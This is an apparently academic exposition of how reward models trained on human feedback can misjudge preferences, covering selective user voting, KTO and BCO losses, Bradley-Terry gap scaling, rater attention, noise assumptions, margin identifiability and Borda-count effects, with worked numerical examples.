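Paid annotators rate whatever they are given, but users of a product can choose not to vote. Suppose 1,000 people use B and half are satisfied. If 20% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied users vote, the developer receives 100 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 67%. If A satisfies 60% of its users, and they vote at the same rate whether satisfied or not, its observed approval rate is 60%. B looks better even though it satisfies a smaller share of its users and every vote was honest.

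Let k be the voting rate of satisfied users divided by that of dissatisfied users. Then

observed odds of approval = k × true odds of approval

In the example, k is 2 for B, so true odds of 1 to 1 look like 2 to 1. On the log-odds scale that many reward models use, missing votes add ln k to a response's score. If k is the same for every response, this constant cancels, and both the ranking and the gaps between scores are correct. Uniform label flips, by contrast, always shrink the gaps. Differences in k distort the gaps and can reverse the ranking. Here, B overtakes A once its k exceeds 1.5.

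Users of the deployed chatbot described in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) often skipped the thumbs-up when it asked a clarifying question and reacted to the final answer instead. A reward model trained on these votes favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to vote at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. The ratio of positive to negative votes differed between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognising the task, without judging the quality of the response.

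Some developers count silence as a negative label. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model for Meta's assistant trained on heart-shaped "Love" reactions, with a response labelled 1 if it received a reaction and 0 if it didn't. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. The observed rate is the share of satisfied users multiplied by their chance of reacting. If response A satisfies 60% of users and 10% of those react, it scores 6%. If response B satisfies 50% and 20% of those react, it scores 10%, which is higher than A even though fewer users were satisfied. Reactions clustered in topics such as emotional bonding with the AI and personal writing. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since users rarely react warmly to being refused, and filtering the data with a safety classifier barely helped.

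Across ten versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions. This is evidence that the model predicted reactions well, but Han and colleagues do not present it as a direct measure of satisfaction. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem with other signals. People often copy a good answer to a factual question into a document, but they rarely copy anything from a casual conversation, even one they enjoyed.

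The standard correction, also used in recommender systems, is to weight each vote by the inverse of its chance of being cast. In the example, each thumbs-up for B counts 5 times and each thumbs-down 10 times, which restores 500 of each. But the developer has to know those chances, and silent users do not reveal whether they were satisfied. From the 150 votes alone, B's true approval could be anywhere between 10%, if every silent user was dissatisfied, and 95%, if every one was satisfied. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the weighting method depends heavily on accurate estimates of the chances and makes results more variable. If only one user in a thousand votes, for example, each vote counts 1,000 times, so a few votes can change the result a lot.

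*CausalRM*, a method for learning from user feedback, combines such weights with a correction for label errors and reports a gain of 49.2% on one safety benchmark. If the weights are estimated from the response alone, all votes on B get the same weight, and B's approval stays at 67%. Correcting that figure requires knowing how much more likely B's satisfied users are to vote than its dissatisfied ones, which could be estimated, for example, by asking a random sample of users who didn't vote.

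### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Most methods for training language models on human judgments originally needed comparisons between responses to the same prompt. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs only individual responses labelled good or bad. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly.

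As in DPO, there is no separate reward model: the reward r of a response is the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. The reference point z is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting point. Training maximises the average of these values:

value of a good example = w_good × σ(λ(r − z))

value of a bad example = w_bad × σ(λ(z − r))

where λ has a similar effect to the penalty weight in DPO, and w_good and w_bad are weights that the developer chooses. Training raises the probability of good examples and lowers that of bad ones. If the model raises the reward of good examples by a crude change that also moves its other output, z rises too and cancels the gain.

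The effect of the weights becomes clear for a response that a share q of raters label good. Because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), its average value is

σ(λ(r − z)) × (q × w_good − (1 − q) × w_bad) + a constant

With z held fixed, training favours the response if the bracket is positive, that is, if q exceeds w_bad/(w_good + w_bad). The default equal weights put the cut-off at 50% approval. If bad examples count three times as much as good ones, the cut-off rises to 75%, which may suit a developer who wants to prevent toxic output. Equal weights also make KTO's loss symmetric, so it resists randomly flipped labels but treats 60% and 90% approval alike, except in how strongly they affect training.

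Weights can also compensate for an imbalance in the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the total weight of the good examples be 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones, so with ten bad examples for every good one, w_good should be 10 to 15 times w_bad. In one test they discarded 90% of the good examples, set w_good to 13.33, and still outperformed DPO. But they deleted these examples at random, so all responses lost good labels at the same rate. One pair of weights can correct for k when it is uniform, but not when it is higher for flattering answers than for clarifying questions.

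In the original experiments, KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a test of school mathematics, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. Halving the weight w_good cut the same model's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 30.5%. Most of the training data came from comparisons, with the chosen response relabelled good and the rejected one bad, so the results are weak evidence of how KTO performs on thumbs ratings that users volunteer.

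Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute part of KTO's success to how it handles contradictory labels. An example whose reward is far from the reference point has almost no influence on training, which protects the model from mislabelled examples but can also keep it from learning from difficult, correct ones. They also proved that, with equal weights, KTO raises the odds of the majority's choice against the minority's. DPO also raises these odds, but only up to a limit. If 60% prefer A to B and λ is 1, DPO multiplies A's odds against B by 1.5, so a model that starts out producing B twice as often as A will still produce B more often after training. Favouring the majority does not protect against skewed noise. If KTO were trained on the comparisons in the Casper example, it would favour A, the worse option.

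*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) reported that KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Its alternative, BCO, trains the language model as an ordinary classifier of good and bad responses, with r as the log odds of a thumbs-up. The paper proved that the classifier's loss is always higher than DPO's loss on the same pairs, so reducing it also limits DPO's loss. Subtracting the midpoint between the average rewards of good and bad examples tightens that limit, and with this shift the classifier performed about as well as DPO. According to *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), the approach keeps training signals informative across examples. Unlike KTO's loss, the classifier's loss distinguishes 60% approval from 90%, though it gives mislabelled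 examples more influence.

Jung and colleagues also addressed a mismatch between the prompts in the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up come from writing requests and most thumbs-down from coding requests, and a model may learn to distinguish the topics instead of the quality of the responses. BCO therefore estimates how likely each prompt is to come from the thumbs-up data and reweights the thumbs-down examples so that both sets cover similar prompts. The correction assumes that the two sets differ only in their mix of prompts, so it can't account for cases where users satisfied with one response to a prompt are more likely to vote than users satisfied with another response to the same prompt.

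## Why choice rates misstate the strength of a preference

Even when most raters prefer the better response in every pair, the learned reward gaps can be too large or too small. The Bradley-Terry model estimates each gap from how often raters agree, but agreement depends on how easy the difference between two responses is to see as well as on how much it matters.

### A typo and a medical error

Suppose two answers are identical except that one contains a typo, and 99% of raters choose the clean one. In another pair, one answer gives the correct dose of a medicine and the other gives a dangerous dose. 70% notice the mistake and choose the correct answer, while the other 30% miss it and choose the dangerous answer because it reads slightly better. Say fixing the typo is worth 1 and correcting the dose is worth 100.

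| | Typo fix | Dose correction |
|---|---|---|
| True gain in utility | 1 | 100 |
| Raters choosing the better answer | 99% | 70% |
| Fitted reward gap | ln 99 = 4.60 | ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 |
| Odds multiplied, at λ = 1 | 99 | 2.3 |
| at λ = 0.5 | 9,801 | 5.4 |
| at λ = 0.1 | 90 quintillion | 4,784 |

If the model originally gave the flawed answer half the time in both cases, training at λ = 1 would reduce the typo to 1% of answers but the dangerous dose only to 30%. Rewards equal to the true utilities would instead leave the typo in 27% of answers and practically eliminate the dangerous dose.

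A weaker penalty helps if the two flaws never compete. At λ = 0.1, the dangerous dose would appear in only 0.02% of answers. But suppose one answer gives the correct dose with a typo, another gives a dangerous dose without one, and the reward model adds the scores it learned for each flaw. The dangerous answer then scores 4.60 − 0.85 = 3.75 higher. Training multiplies its odds by 42 at λ = 1 and by 1,800 at λ = 0.5, even though the majority was right in both of the original pairs.

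The typo produces such a large gap partly because the two answers are otherwise identical. A choice rate measures the difference in utility relative to the noise in the comparison, and this comparison has very little noise because anything else a rater likes or dislikes applies equally to both answers.

If choices responded equally sharply to utility in every pair, the learned gaps would all be too large or too small by the same factor, and a developer could compensate by changing λ. In this example, however, the factor is 4.60 units of reward per unit of utility for the typo fix and 0.0085 for the dose correction, less than 1/500 as large.

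More careful raters would only partly solve the problem. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of an obvious spelling error and dangerously wrong medical advice. If nearly all raters spot both errors, they choose the corrected version close to 100% of the time in each case, and Bradley-Terry gives the two corrections equal importance.

### Unanimous labels

If all raters agree, the log odds are infinite. The loss on a correctly predicted label is ln(1 + exp(−gap)), which is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

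This problem affects most training data, because a pair with only one label is always unanimous. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) compare it to the overconfidence of classifiers trained on perfectly separable examples. They argue that neural networks partly prevent it. If a network gives similar responses similar scores, it can't fit an extreme gap to one pair without affecting other pairs, whose labels may disagree.

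*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that if one response always wins, the infinite reward gap makes DPO's optimal language model give the other response zero probability. The penalty weight λ can slow the approach to this solution but can't change it. With one label per pair and a model flexible enough to fit each response separately, the loss reaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses have zero probability and the chosen ones have any probability above zero. The model can therefore end up almost never producing the chosen responses either.

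Developers can limit the reward gap by adding a penalty to the loss, but the penalty then determines how large the gap is. If the penalty for a single label is c times the square of the gap, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 2.8 when c is 0.01 and 4.7 when c is 0.001, whether the label concerns a typo or a dangerous dose. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proposes a more elaborate penalty and proves that it keeps the best solution away from probabilities of 0 and 1. Developers can also change the penalty on the language model. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, reports that replacing the KL divergence with the χ² divergence gives an algorithm that is provably robust to over-optimisation, unlike standard DPO.

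Repeated votes don't determine the strength of a preference when they are unanimous. A common correction adds half a vote to each side, which gives an estimated reward gap of ln(10.5/0.5) = 3.04 after ten unanimous votes and 5.30 after a hundred. The estimate grows with the number of votes even if the preference stays the same.

Large differences in quality are also the hardest to measure from choices, because a small error in a nearly unanimous choice rate produces a large error in the estimated reward gap. If the true choice rate is 50% and the estimate is one percentage point too low, the gap is wrong by 0.04. If the true rate is 99%, the same error changes the gap by 0.70. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, derive a bound on the error that grows in the same way, and conclude that comparisons should pair responses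 with fairly similar rewards.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

A choice rate near 50% is also ambiguous. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proposes this model of a comparison:

log odds of A over B = default + attention × (true utility of A − true utility of B)

True utility here means the value a rater would assign after taking in all the relevant information. Attention, which is never negative, plays the role of β but can differ from pair to pair. The default is a tendency to choose one response regardless of the difference in true utility, for instance because it comes first or has a familiar format.

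The model draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of examining the options. If each unit of information takes effort κ, the best strategy gives log odds equal to a starting tendency plus the difference in payoff divided by κ. Attention is then 1/κ, so raters respond strongly to differences that are easy to check, such as typos, and weakly to those that are hard to check. Xing presents the theory as a motivation for the model. Applying the formula to comparisons in general is a further assumption.

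Suppose the default is zero. A pair can be hard to judge because the responses are close (a difference of 0.2 with attention of 1) or because a large difference is hard to see (a difference of 20 with attention of 0.01). The log odds are 0.2 in both cases, so 55% of raters choose the better response and Bradley-Terry fits the same small gap, even though choosing the worse response is a hundred times as serious a mistake in the second case.

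Low attention also makes it expensive to learn which response is better. Xing proves that if the difference is either +δ or −δ, identifying its sign with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least

3.24 / (attention × δ)²

labels. That is 81 labels when attention times δ is 0.2, and 8,100 if attention is ten times lower. With zero attention, no number of labels is enough.

To measure how much this sharpness can vary, Xing reanalysed a perception experiment with known true differences. In 31,854 trials, 25 participants judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. A one-step increase in the difference raised the log odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and 2.70 for the most sensitive, six times as much. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the difference's direction and size together, but only 0.0001 bits about its size alone.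 Response time carried 0.035 bits about its size. The task had correct answers and was much simpler than judging text, so these figures may not apply to preferences between chatbot responses.

Raters' defaults can make the worse response win most comparisons. If B is better by 5, attention is 0.1 and raters have a default of 1 in favour of A's format, the log odds for A are 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so A wins 62% of comparisons.

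### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

Differences in attention can also reverse the learned ranking when there are no defaults and every majority is correct. Xing gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true utilities are 2, 1 and 0. B and C might be nearly identical apart from a visible error in C, while A has a different layout and is hard to compare with either. Let ε be a small positive number.

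| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Choice rate if ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% |

No set of rewards matches all three rows. If A is ahead of B by ε and B is ahead of C by 5ε, then A has to be ahead of C by 6ε, but the choices put it ahead by only ε. The fit has to compromise. For small gaps and equal numbers of comparisons, it is close to an ordinary least-squares fit, which minimises

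(A − B − ε)² + (A − C − ε)² + (B − C − 5ε)²

where the letters stand for rewards. Fixing C at 0 and setting the derivatives to zero gives

2A − B = 2ε

2B − A = 4ε

so A's reward is 8ε/3 and B's is 10ε/3. The mismatch of 5ε is spread evenly over the three pairs. A's lead over B, which was only ε, loses 5ε/3 and becomes a deficit of 2ε/3. B ranks first although A is best and won both of its comparisons.

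The result also holds for larger gaps. If ε is 0.4, the exact fit gives A a reward of 0.98 and B a reward of 1.11. At λ = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of B against A by 3.4.

When no rewards match the choice rates, fitting produces the rewards whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often raters compare it (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*).

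The ranking can therefore depend on which comparisons a developer collects. In Xing's example with small gaps, suppose raters compare A with B three times as often as they compare each of the other pairs. The A–B pair then absorbs only one-seventh of the mismatch, or 5ε/7, and A stays ahead by 2ε/7. If raters compare A with B only twice as often, the two responses tie. The true utilities and the choice rates are the same in all these cases.

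### The cycle test

Xing proves that Bradley-Terry rewards can match a set of choice rates exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. In the example, the log odds from A to B to C and back to A add up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no Bradley-Terry rewards can match the choice rates exactly.

If the log odds are differences between rewards, they sum to zero around any cycle, because each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Conversely, if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle, we can fix one response's reward at zero and find each of the others by adding up the log odds along any path to it, since all paths give the same total.

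If attention is the same everywhere and there are no defaults, the data pass the test, and the rewards equal the true utilities times a constant. Xing found that public votes on chatbots fail the test by a small but statistically significant amount. Varying attention could explain the failure, as could other causes such as pooling different voters.

But passing the test doesn't show that the rewards measure utility. Suppose raters give every concise response a bonus of 1 in log odds, whatever its content. The bonus cancels around any cycle, so Bradley-Terry fits it perfectly and includes it in the reward.

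Pukdee and colleagues describe another way to get a perfect fit. A developer can create comparisons automatically by drawing each winner from a strong model and each loser, independently, from a weak one. The resulting data always fit Bradley-Terry, with a reward of

ln(probability under the strong model / probability under the weak model)

An answer that the strong model writes 30 times as often as the weak model does gets a reward of 3.4, whether the difference in their behavior is important or trivial.

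### Many explanations for the same choices

A more flexible reward model or more labels of the same kind can't separate utility from attention and defaults. Xing proves that any utilities and any levels of attention can explain a given set of choice rates, as long as the defaults are free to make up the difference. The 70% choice rate for the correct dose, for example, has log odds of 0.85, which fit all of these explanations:

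| True advantage of the correct dose | Attention | Default in its favour | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.0085 | 0 | 0.85 |
| −100 | 0.0085 | 1.70 | 0.85 |

In the last row, even the sign of the difference is wrong. Ruling out defaults restores the order, because every majority must then favour the better response. The sizes of the differences remain unknown, because attention can vary freely between pairs. Any utilities that agree with the majorities will fit if each pair's attention equals its log odds divided by its utility difference.

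### An impossibility theorem

Sun and colleagues doubt that the sizes of reward differences matter. They argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, since any transformation that preserves the order leaves the best response unchanged. This is true if a system generates several answers and returns the one with the highest reward, or if training can make the model give the best possible answer to every prompt. But when improving the answer to one prompt worsens the answer to another, the order of responses within each prompt doesn't determine which model is better.

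This trade-off underlies Whitfill and Slocum's theorem that ordinal feedback alone can't always identify the best model. The theorem applies to any method that uses a set of models that training could produce and any number of comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical prompt, model 2 gives the better answer to a request for a poem, and they are identical on everything else. Now imagine two developers:

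| | Model 1's advantage on the medical prompt | Model 2's advantage on the poem | Better model overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 100 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Second developer | 1 | 100 | Model 2 |

Both developers prefer the same answer to each prompt, so they give identical labels to every pair of responses. The method receives the same data from both and must select the same model, which is wrong for one of the developers.

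The theorem depends on the trade-off between the medical answer and the poem. If training could also produce a third model that gives both the better medical answer and the better poem, both developers would choose it, and knowing which response to each prompt is better would be enough to identify it. The example assumes that the two prompts are equally common. Even a developer who knows how often users send each prompt still needs to know how much each improvement is worth to choose between the original two models.

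Whitfill and Slocum also prove that two reward functions rank all models in the same way if and only if one equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant that can differ between prompts. To rank models correctly, the rewards for the medical answers and the poems must therefore use the same unit, but they can have different zero points. Their question about payment is one way to find that unit.

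A different kind of binary judgment could also reveal the strength of a preference. In the example, one could ask a developer which of the two improvements matters more, and a single answer would settle the choice of model. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that, under reasonable assumptions, utilities can be determined up to a common scale and a constant from enough judgments about which of two differences is larger. Their method infers such judgments from signals like response times, treating a faster choice by the same rater as a sign of a stronger preference. The theorem therefore applies to the comparisons developers usually collect, in which raters see two responses to one prompt, but does not rule out learning strength from every kind of binary question.

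### Can repeated choices reveal strength?

The proof assumes that each developer always chooses the better response. Real raters are inconsistent, and their inconsistency can show how much better one option is than another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that error-free comparisons reveal only how the options rank, whereas comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise also reveal the sizes of the differences. If raters choose A over B 60% of the time and C over D 90% of the time, and the noise is the same in both pairs, the difference between C and D must be larger.

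Kaufmann and colleagues use this to defend ordinary reward models, which can estimate choice probabilities by pooling similar pairs even if each pair has only one label. In their simulations, the differences learned by standard Bradley-Terry models correlated with the true ones. They still consider this information indirect and potentially weak, because it depends on data quality and on whether the model's assumptions hold.

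The most important assumption is the shape of the noise, which has a large effect on the inferred strength of a preference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, notes that different noise structures lead to different objectives for fitting rewards. The table converts choice rates of 70% and 99% into utility differences under four symmetric shapes. Each shape has its own units, so only the ratios in the last column are comparable.

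| Shape of the noise in the difference | Gap at 70% | Gap at 99% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.40 | 0.98 | 2.5 |
| Normal | 0.52 | 2.33 | 4.4 |
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 0.85 | 4.60 | 5.4 |
| Cauchy (very heavy tails) | 0.73 | 31.8 | 44 |

All four agree on which response is better in each pair and fit both choice rates perfectly, yet the second preference could be anywhere from 2.5 to 44 times as strong as the first.

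A developer could test the shape of the noise by comparing chains of responses. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. A should then beat C 84.5% of the time if the noise is logistic and 85.3% if it is normal. Telling 84.5% from 85.3% would take about 8,000 votes between A and C, even if the first two rates were known exactly. The test also assumes that the noise is equal for all three pairs, which is not true in the typo and dangerous-dose examples.

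Whitfill and Slocum object that most pairs in preference datasets have a single label, which cannot show how often raters would make the same choice again. Sun and colleagues contrast these datasets with public chatbot rankings, where the Bradley-Terry model is fitted to many more comparisons per item. One such ranking used more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, and each model appeared in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, N responses typically have only N/2 comparisons between them.

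Pooling similar pairs can recover their average choice rate, but it can't show whether raters found the differences trivial or failed to notice them. Pooling also requires some connection between the pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a dataset comparing poems only with poems and code only with code provides no basis for comparing the utility of a poem with that of a program.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the payments their raters stated contradict Bradley-Terry, because the amounts were more concentrated around the centre than a logistic distribution and had thinner tails. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise in each comparison but doesn't restrict how utility differences are distributed across a dataset.

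### When known margins fix the scale

Some datasets record how strongly a rater prefers the chosen response, for example on a scale from 1 to 3. A developer can convert this strength into a margin, an amount by which the reward gap should exceed zero. An analysis from September 2026, in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, works out when such margins are enough to determine the unit of reward. For each comparison it defines a score,

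score = (reward gap − margin) / q

where q is the noise scale of the prompt. Without margins, doubling all the rewards and q leaves every score unchanged, so the scale is impossible to determine. Adding margins in fixed units can remove this freedom, but only if they don't fit together too neatly.

Suppose a prompt has three responses with rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and q is 2. Neighboring rewards differ by 2, and the first and third differ by 4.

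| | First over second | Second over third | First over third | First two scores minus the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | 2 | 2 | 4 | |
| Scores with margins 1, 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scores with margins 1, 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The rewards cancel in the last column because the first two gaps add up to the third. This leaves minus the same combination of margins, divided by q. With margins of 1, 1 and 1, that combination is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so −0.5 = −1/q and q must be 2. With margins of 1, 1 and 2, the combination is 0, so the scores don't determine q. For example, a noise scale of 1 and rewards of 3, 1.5 and 0 would give the same scores.

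The theorem generalises this example. The scores determine q and all the compared reward gaps if and only if the margins cannot be written as differences between numbers assigned to the responses, one number per response. Margins that add up the way utility differences do therefore don't help to determine q and the gaps, because the rewards can account for them.

Existing datasets almost never meet the condition. An audit of HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets with strength ratings, left out ties and comparisons of a response with itself:

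| | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 6,765 | 22,756 |
| Prompts with only one pair of responses | 6,764 | 22,112 |
| Prompts that meet the condition | 0 | 12 |

In 11 of the 12 cases, the same pair appeared with different strength ratings. Only one case involved a genuine cycle of responses.

Even for those 12 prompts, the noise scale can't be read directly from the data. The theorem assumes the scores are known, but a dataset contains only choices and strength ratings, so a developer would first have to estimate the scores from them. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* therefore trains a single network to predict q from features of the prompt, pooling information across the whole dataset. The predicted scale may reflect uncertainty among raters, the difficulty of the task or errors in the models used to estimate it, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it matches the true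 noise.

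## What voting theory shows about raters who disagree

Raters with different tastes can shrink or reverse a learned reward gap even if each follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In the table, a rater's gap is that rater's utility for A minus their utility for B, and β is 1.

| Raters' gaps | Average gap | Share choosing A | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 2.00 |
| Half 3, half 1 | 2 | 84.2% | 1.67 |
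| Half 6, half −2 | 2 | 55.8% | 0.23 |
| 70% 1, 30% −3 | −0.2 | 52.6% | 0.10 |
| 70% 1, 30% −1,000 | −299.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |

The fit depends only on the share choosing A. The average gap is 2 in the first three rows, but the fitted gap falls as the raters disagree more, because the logistic curve flattens at both ends. Raising the gap from 2 to 6 for half of the raters increases their rate of choosing A only from 88% to 99.8%, while reducing it from 2 to −2 for the other half lowers their rate from 88% to 12%. At λ = 0.1, a gap of 2 would multiply the odds of A by about 490 million, whereas the fitted gap of 0.23 multiplies them by 10.

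The last two rows follow an example from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025). Most raters gain a little from A and the rest lose enough that B is better on average, yet A gets the higher reward. Increasing the minority's loss from 3 to 1,000 hardly changes the labels, because these raters already chose B 95% of the time. If everyone in the majority has a gap of 1, A gets the higher reward whenever the majority exceeds 68.4% of raters, however much the others lose.

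Aouad and colleagues describe the pooled fit as a weighted average of raters' tastes. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that the feature differences between paired responses are normally distributed. Each rater's weight is then the average of p(1 − p) across pairs, where p is the rater's chance of choosing response A. A rater who is evenly split on every pair has a weight of 0.25, and one who always chooses with 99% certainty has a weight of 0.0099. Once a rater's tastes are strong, doubling them roughly halves the weight, so the formula implies that the rater's influence levels off. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the fit ignores the most certain raters.

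### Borda count

With three or more responses, the pooled fit follows an old voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average rate of winning against the responses that raters compare it with. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in their Theorem 3.1 that one response gets a higher learned reward than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof. Where the loss is lowest, its derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which means that for every response y

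Borda count of y = average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

Raising r(y) raises every term on the right, so a response with a higher count must have a higher reward. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found this equation before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, but all three assumed that a single set of rewards had generated the choices. The theorem holds without that assumption, though it requires unlimited data, a separate reward for every response, and pairs of responses drawn independently from the same pool.

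Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses the response they like better.

| Response | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

Sixty percent of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and all of them prefer B to C. In each pair, the majority therefore prefers the option with the higher average utility. The pooled fit still scores B 0.31 above A, because B's unanimous win over C raises its Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such cases exist (Proposition 3.3). Borda count also explains Xing's example of varying attention, in which B won 64% of its comparisons on average and A won 60%.

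Many developers first take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winner. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so the order is now correct. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF also respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each pair, but the majority is then one person, who may disagree with most other raters.

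Real reward models can depart from Borda count because one network scores all responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the learned order can even contradict a unanimous preference. All comparisons share the same weights, so the fit can reverse a pair that every rater ordered the same way in order to match other comparisons that affect the loss more.

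### Why extreme utilities count for little

When raters always choose the response they like better, the share of random rivals a response beats with a given rater is its percentile in that rater's utilities. The response's Borda count is therefore its average percentile across raters (Proposition 3.5 of Siththaranjan and colleagues). If a rater's utilities are normally distributed, moving a response from the average to one standard deviation above it raises its percentile from 50 to 84, but moving it from three standard deviations above the average to four raises its percentile only from 99.87 to 99.997.

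In the earlier college-admissions example, 80% of the chatbot's users are from well-off families. Suppose an answer about grants is half a standard deviation below average for them and four standard deviations above average for everyone else. Its average utility is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 4 = 0.4, which is better than an answer that everyone finds average. Its Borda count is 0.8 × 31% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 45%, which is worse than that answer's 50%. The count would still be about 45% if the answer were 100 standard deviations above average for the students who need grants.

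The percentiles also favour compromise. A response that everyone finds acceptable can outrank one that some people love and others dislike, and critics of Borda count have long complained that it rewards blandness. Whether this is a fault depends on how much people gain from the divisive response, which the percentiles don't record.

### Third answers and middling summaries

The Borda count is an average over rival answers, so it depends on which rivals the developer samples. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups of users and three answers.

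| Answer | Utility for group 1 | Utility for group 2 | Average | Win rate against answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 57.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 52.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | |

Answer 2 is best on average and wins 50.2% of its direct comparisons with answer 1, but answer 1 does better than answer 2 against answer 3. If answer 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two share the rest equally, answer 2 has the highest Borda count, but if answer 3 makes up 4%, answer 1 does. The switch occurs at about 3.7%, even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences. When all three are sampled equally, answer 1 has the highest count if β is 1 and answer 2 does if β is 0.5, so the raters' consistency can also change the result.

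The dependence on sampling is general, although the margins in this example are too small to detect with the number of votes in a real dataset. It arises easily with language models because they write the same answer in many ways. A developer who samples a second, reworded copy of answer 3 doubles its share. One proposed remedy gives responses less weight in the loss when many others are similar to them. This keeps the learned rewards stable when near-copies appear, but the developer has to decide how to measure similarity.

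Shirali and colleagues also describe three equally large groups of people who judge summaries.

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary beats each of the others because two groups mildly prefer it and one strongly objects, but its average utility is the lowest of the three. With β at 1 it wins only 50.3% of comparisons, so at λ = 0.1 training raises its odds against the short summary by 14%. Training on average utilities would have cut those odds by a factor of 28. If raters chose the summary they prefer more reliably, the medium summary's share would rise towards 67%, and training would favour it strongly.

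### Why comparisons can't reveal average utility

No method of using comparisons, including the Borda count, can avoid these errors in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for raters with different tastes (their Theorem 3.4), using the same evenly split pair they used for noisy perceptions.

That proof concerns raters who always choose the response that is better for them. Adding Bradley-Terry noise to their choices doesn't help, because the pooled comparisons don't show how consistent each rater is. If every rater has a gap of 0.10 in favour of A, A wins 52.6% of comparisons and is better on average. A also wins 52.6% if 70% of raters have a gap of 1 in favour of A and 30% have a gap of 3 in favour of B, but then B is better on average.

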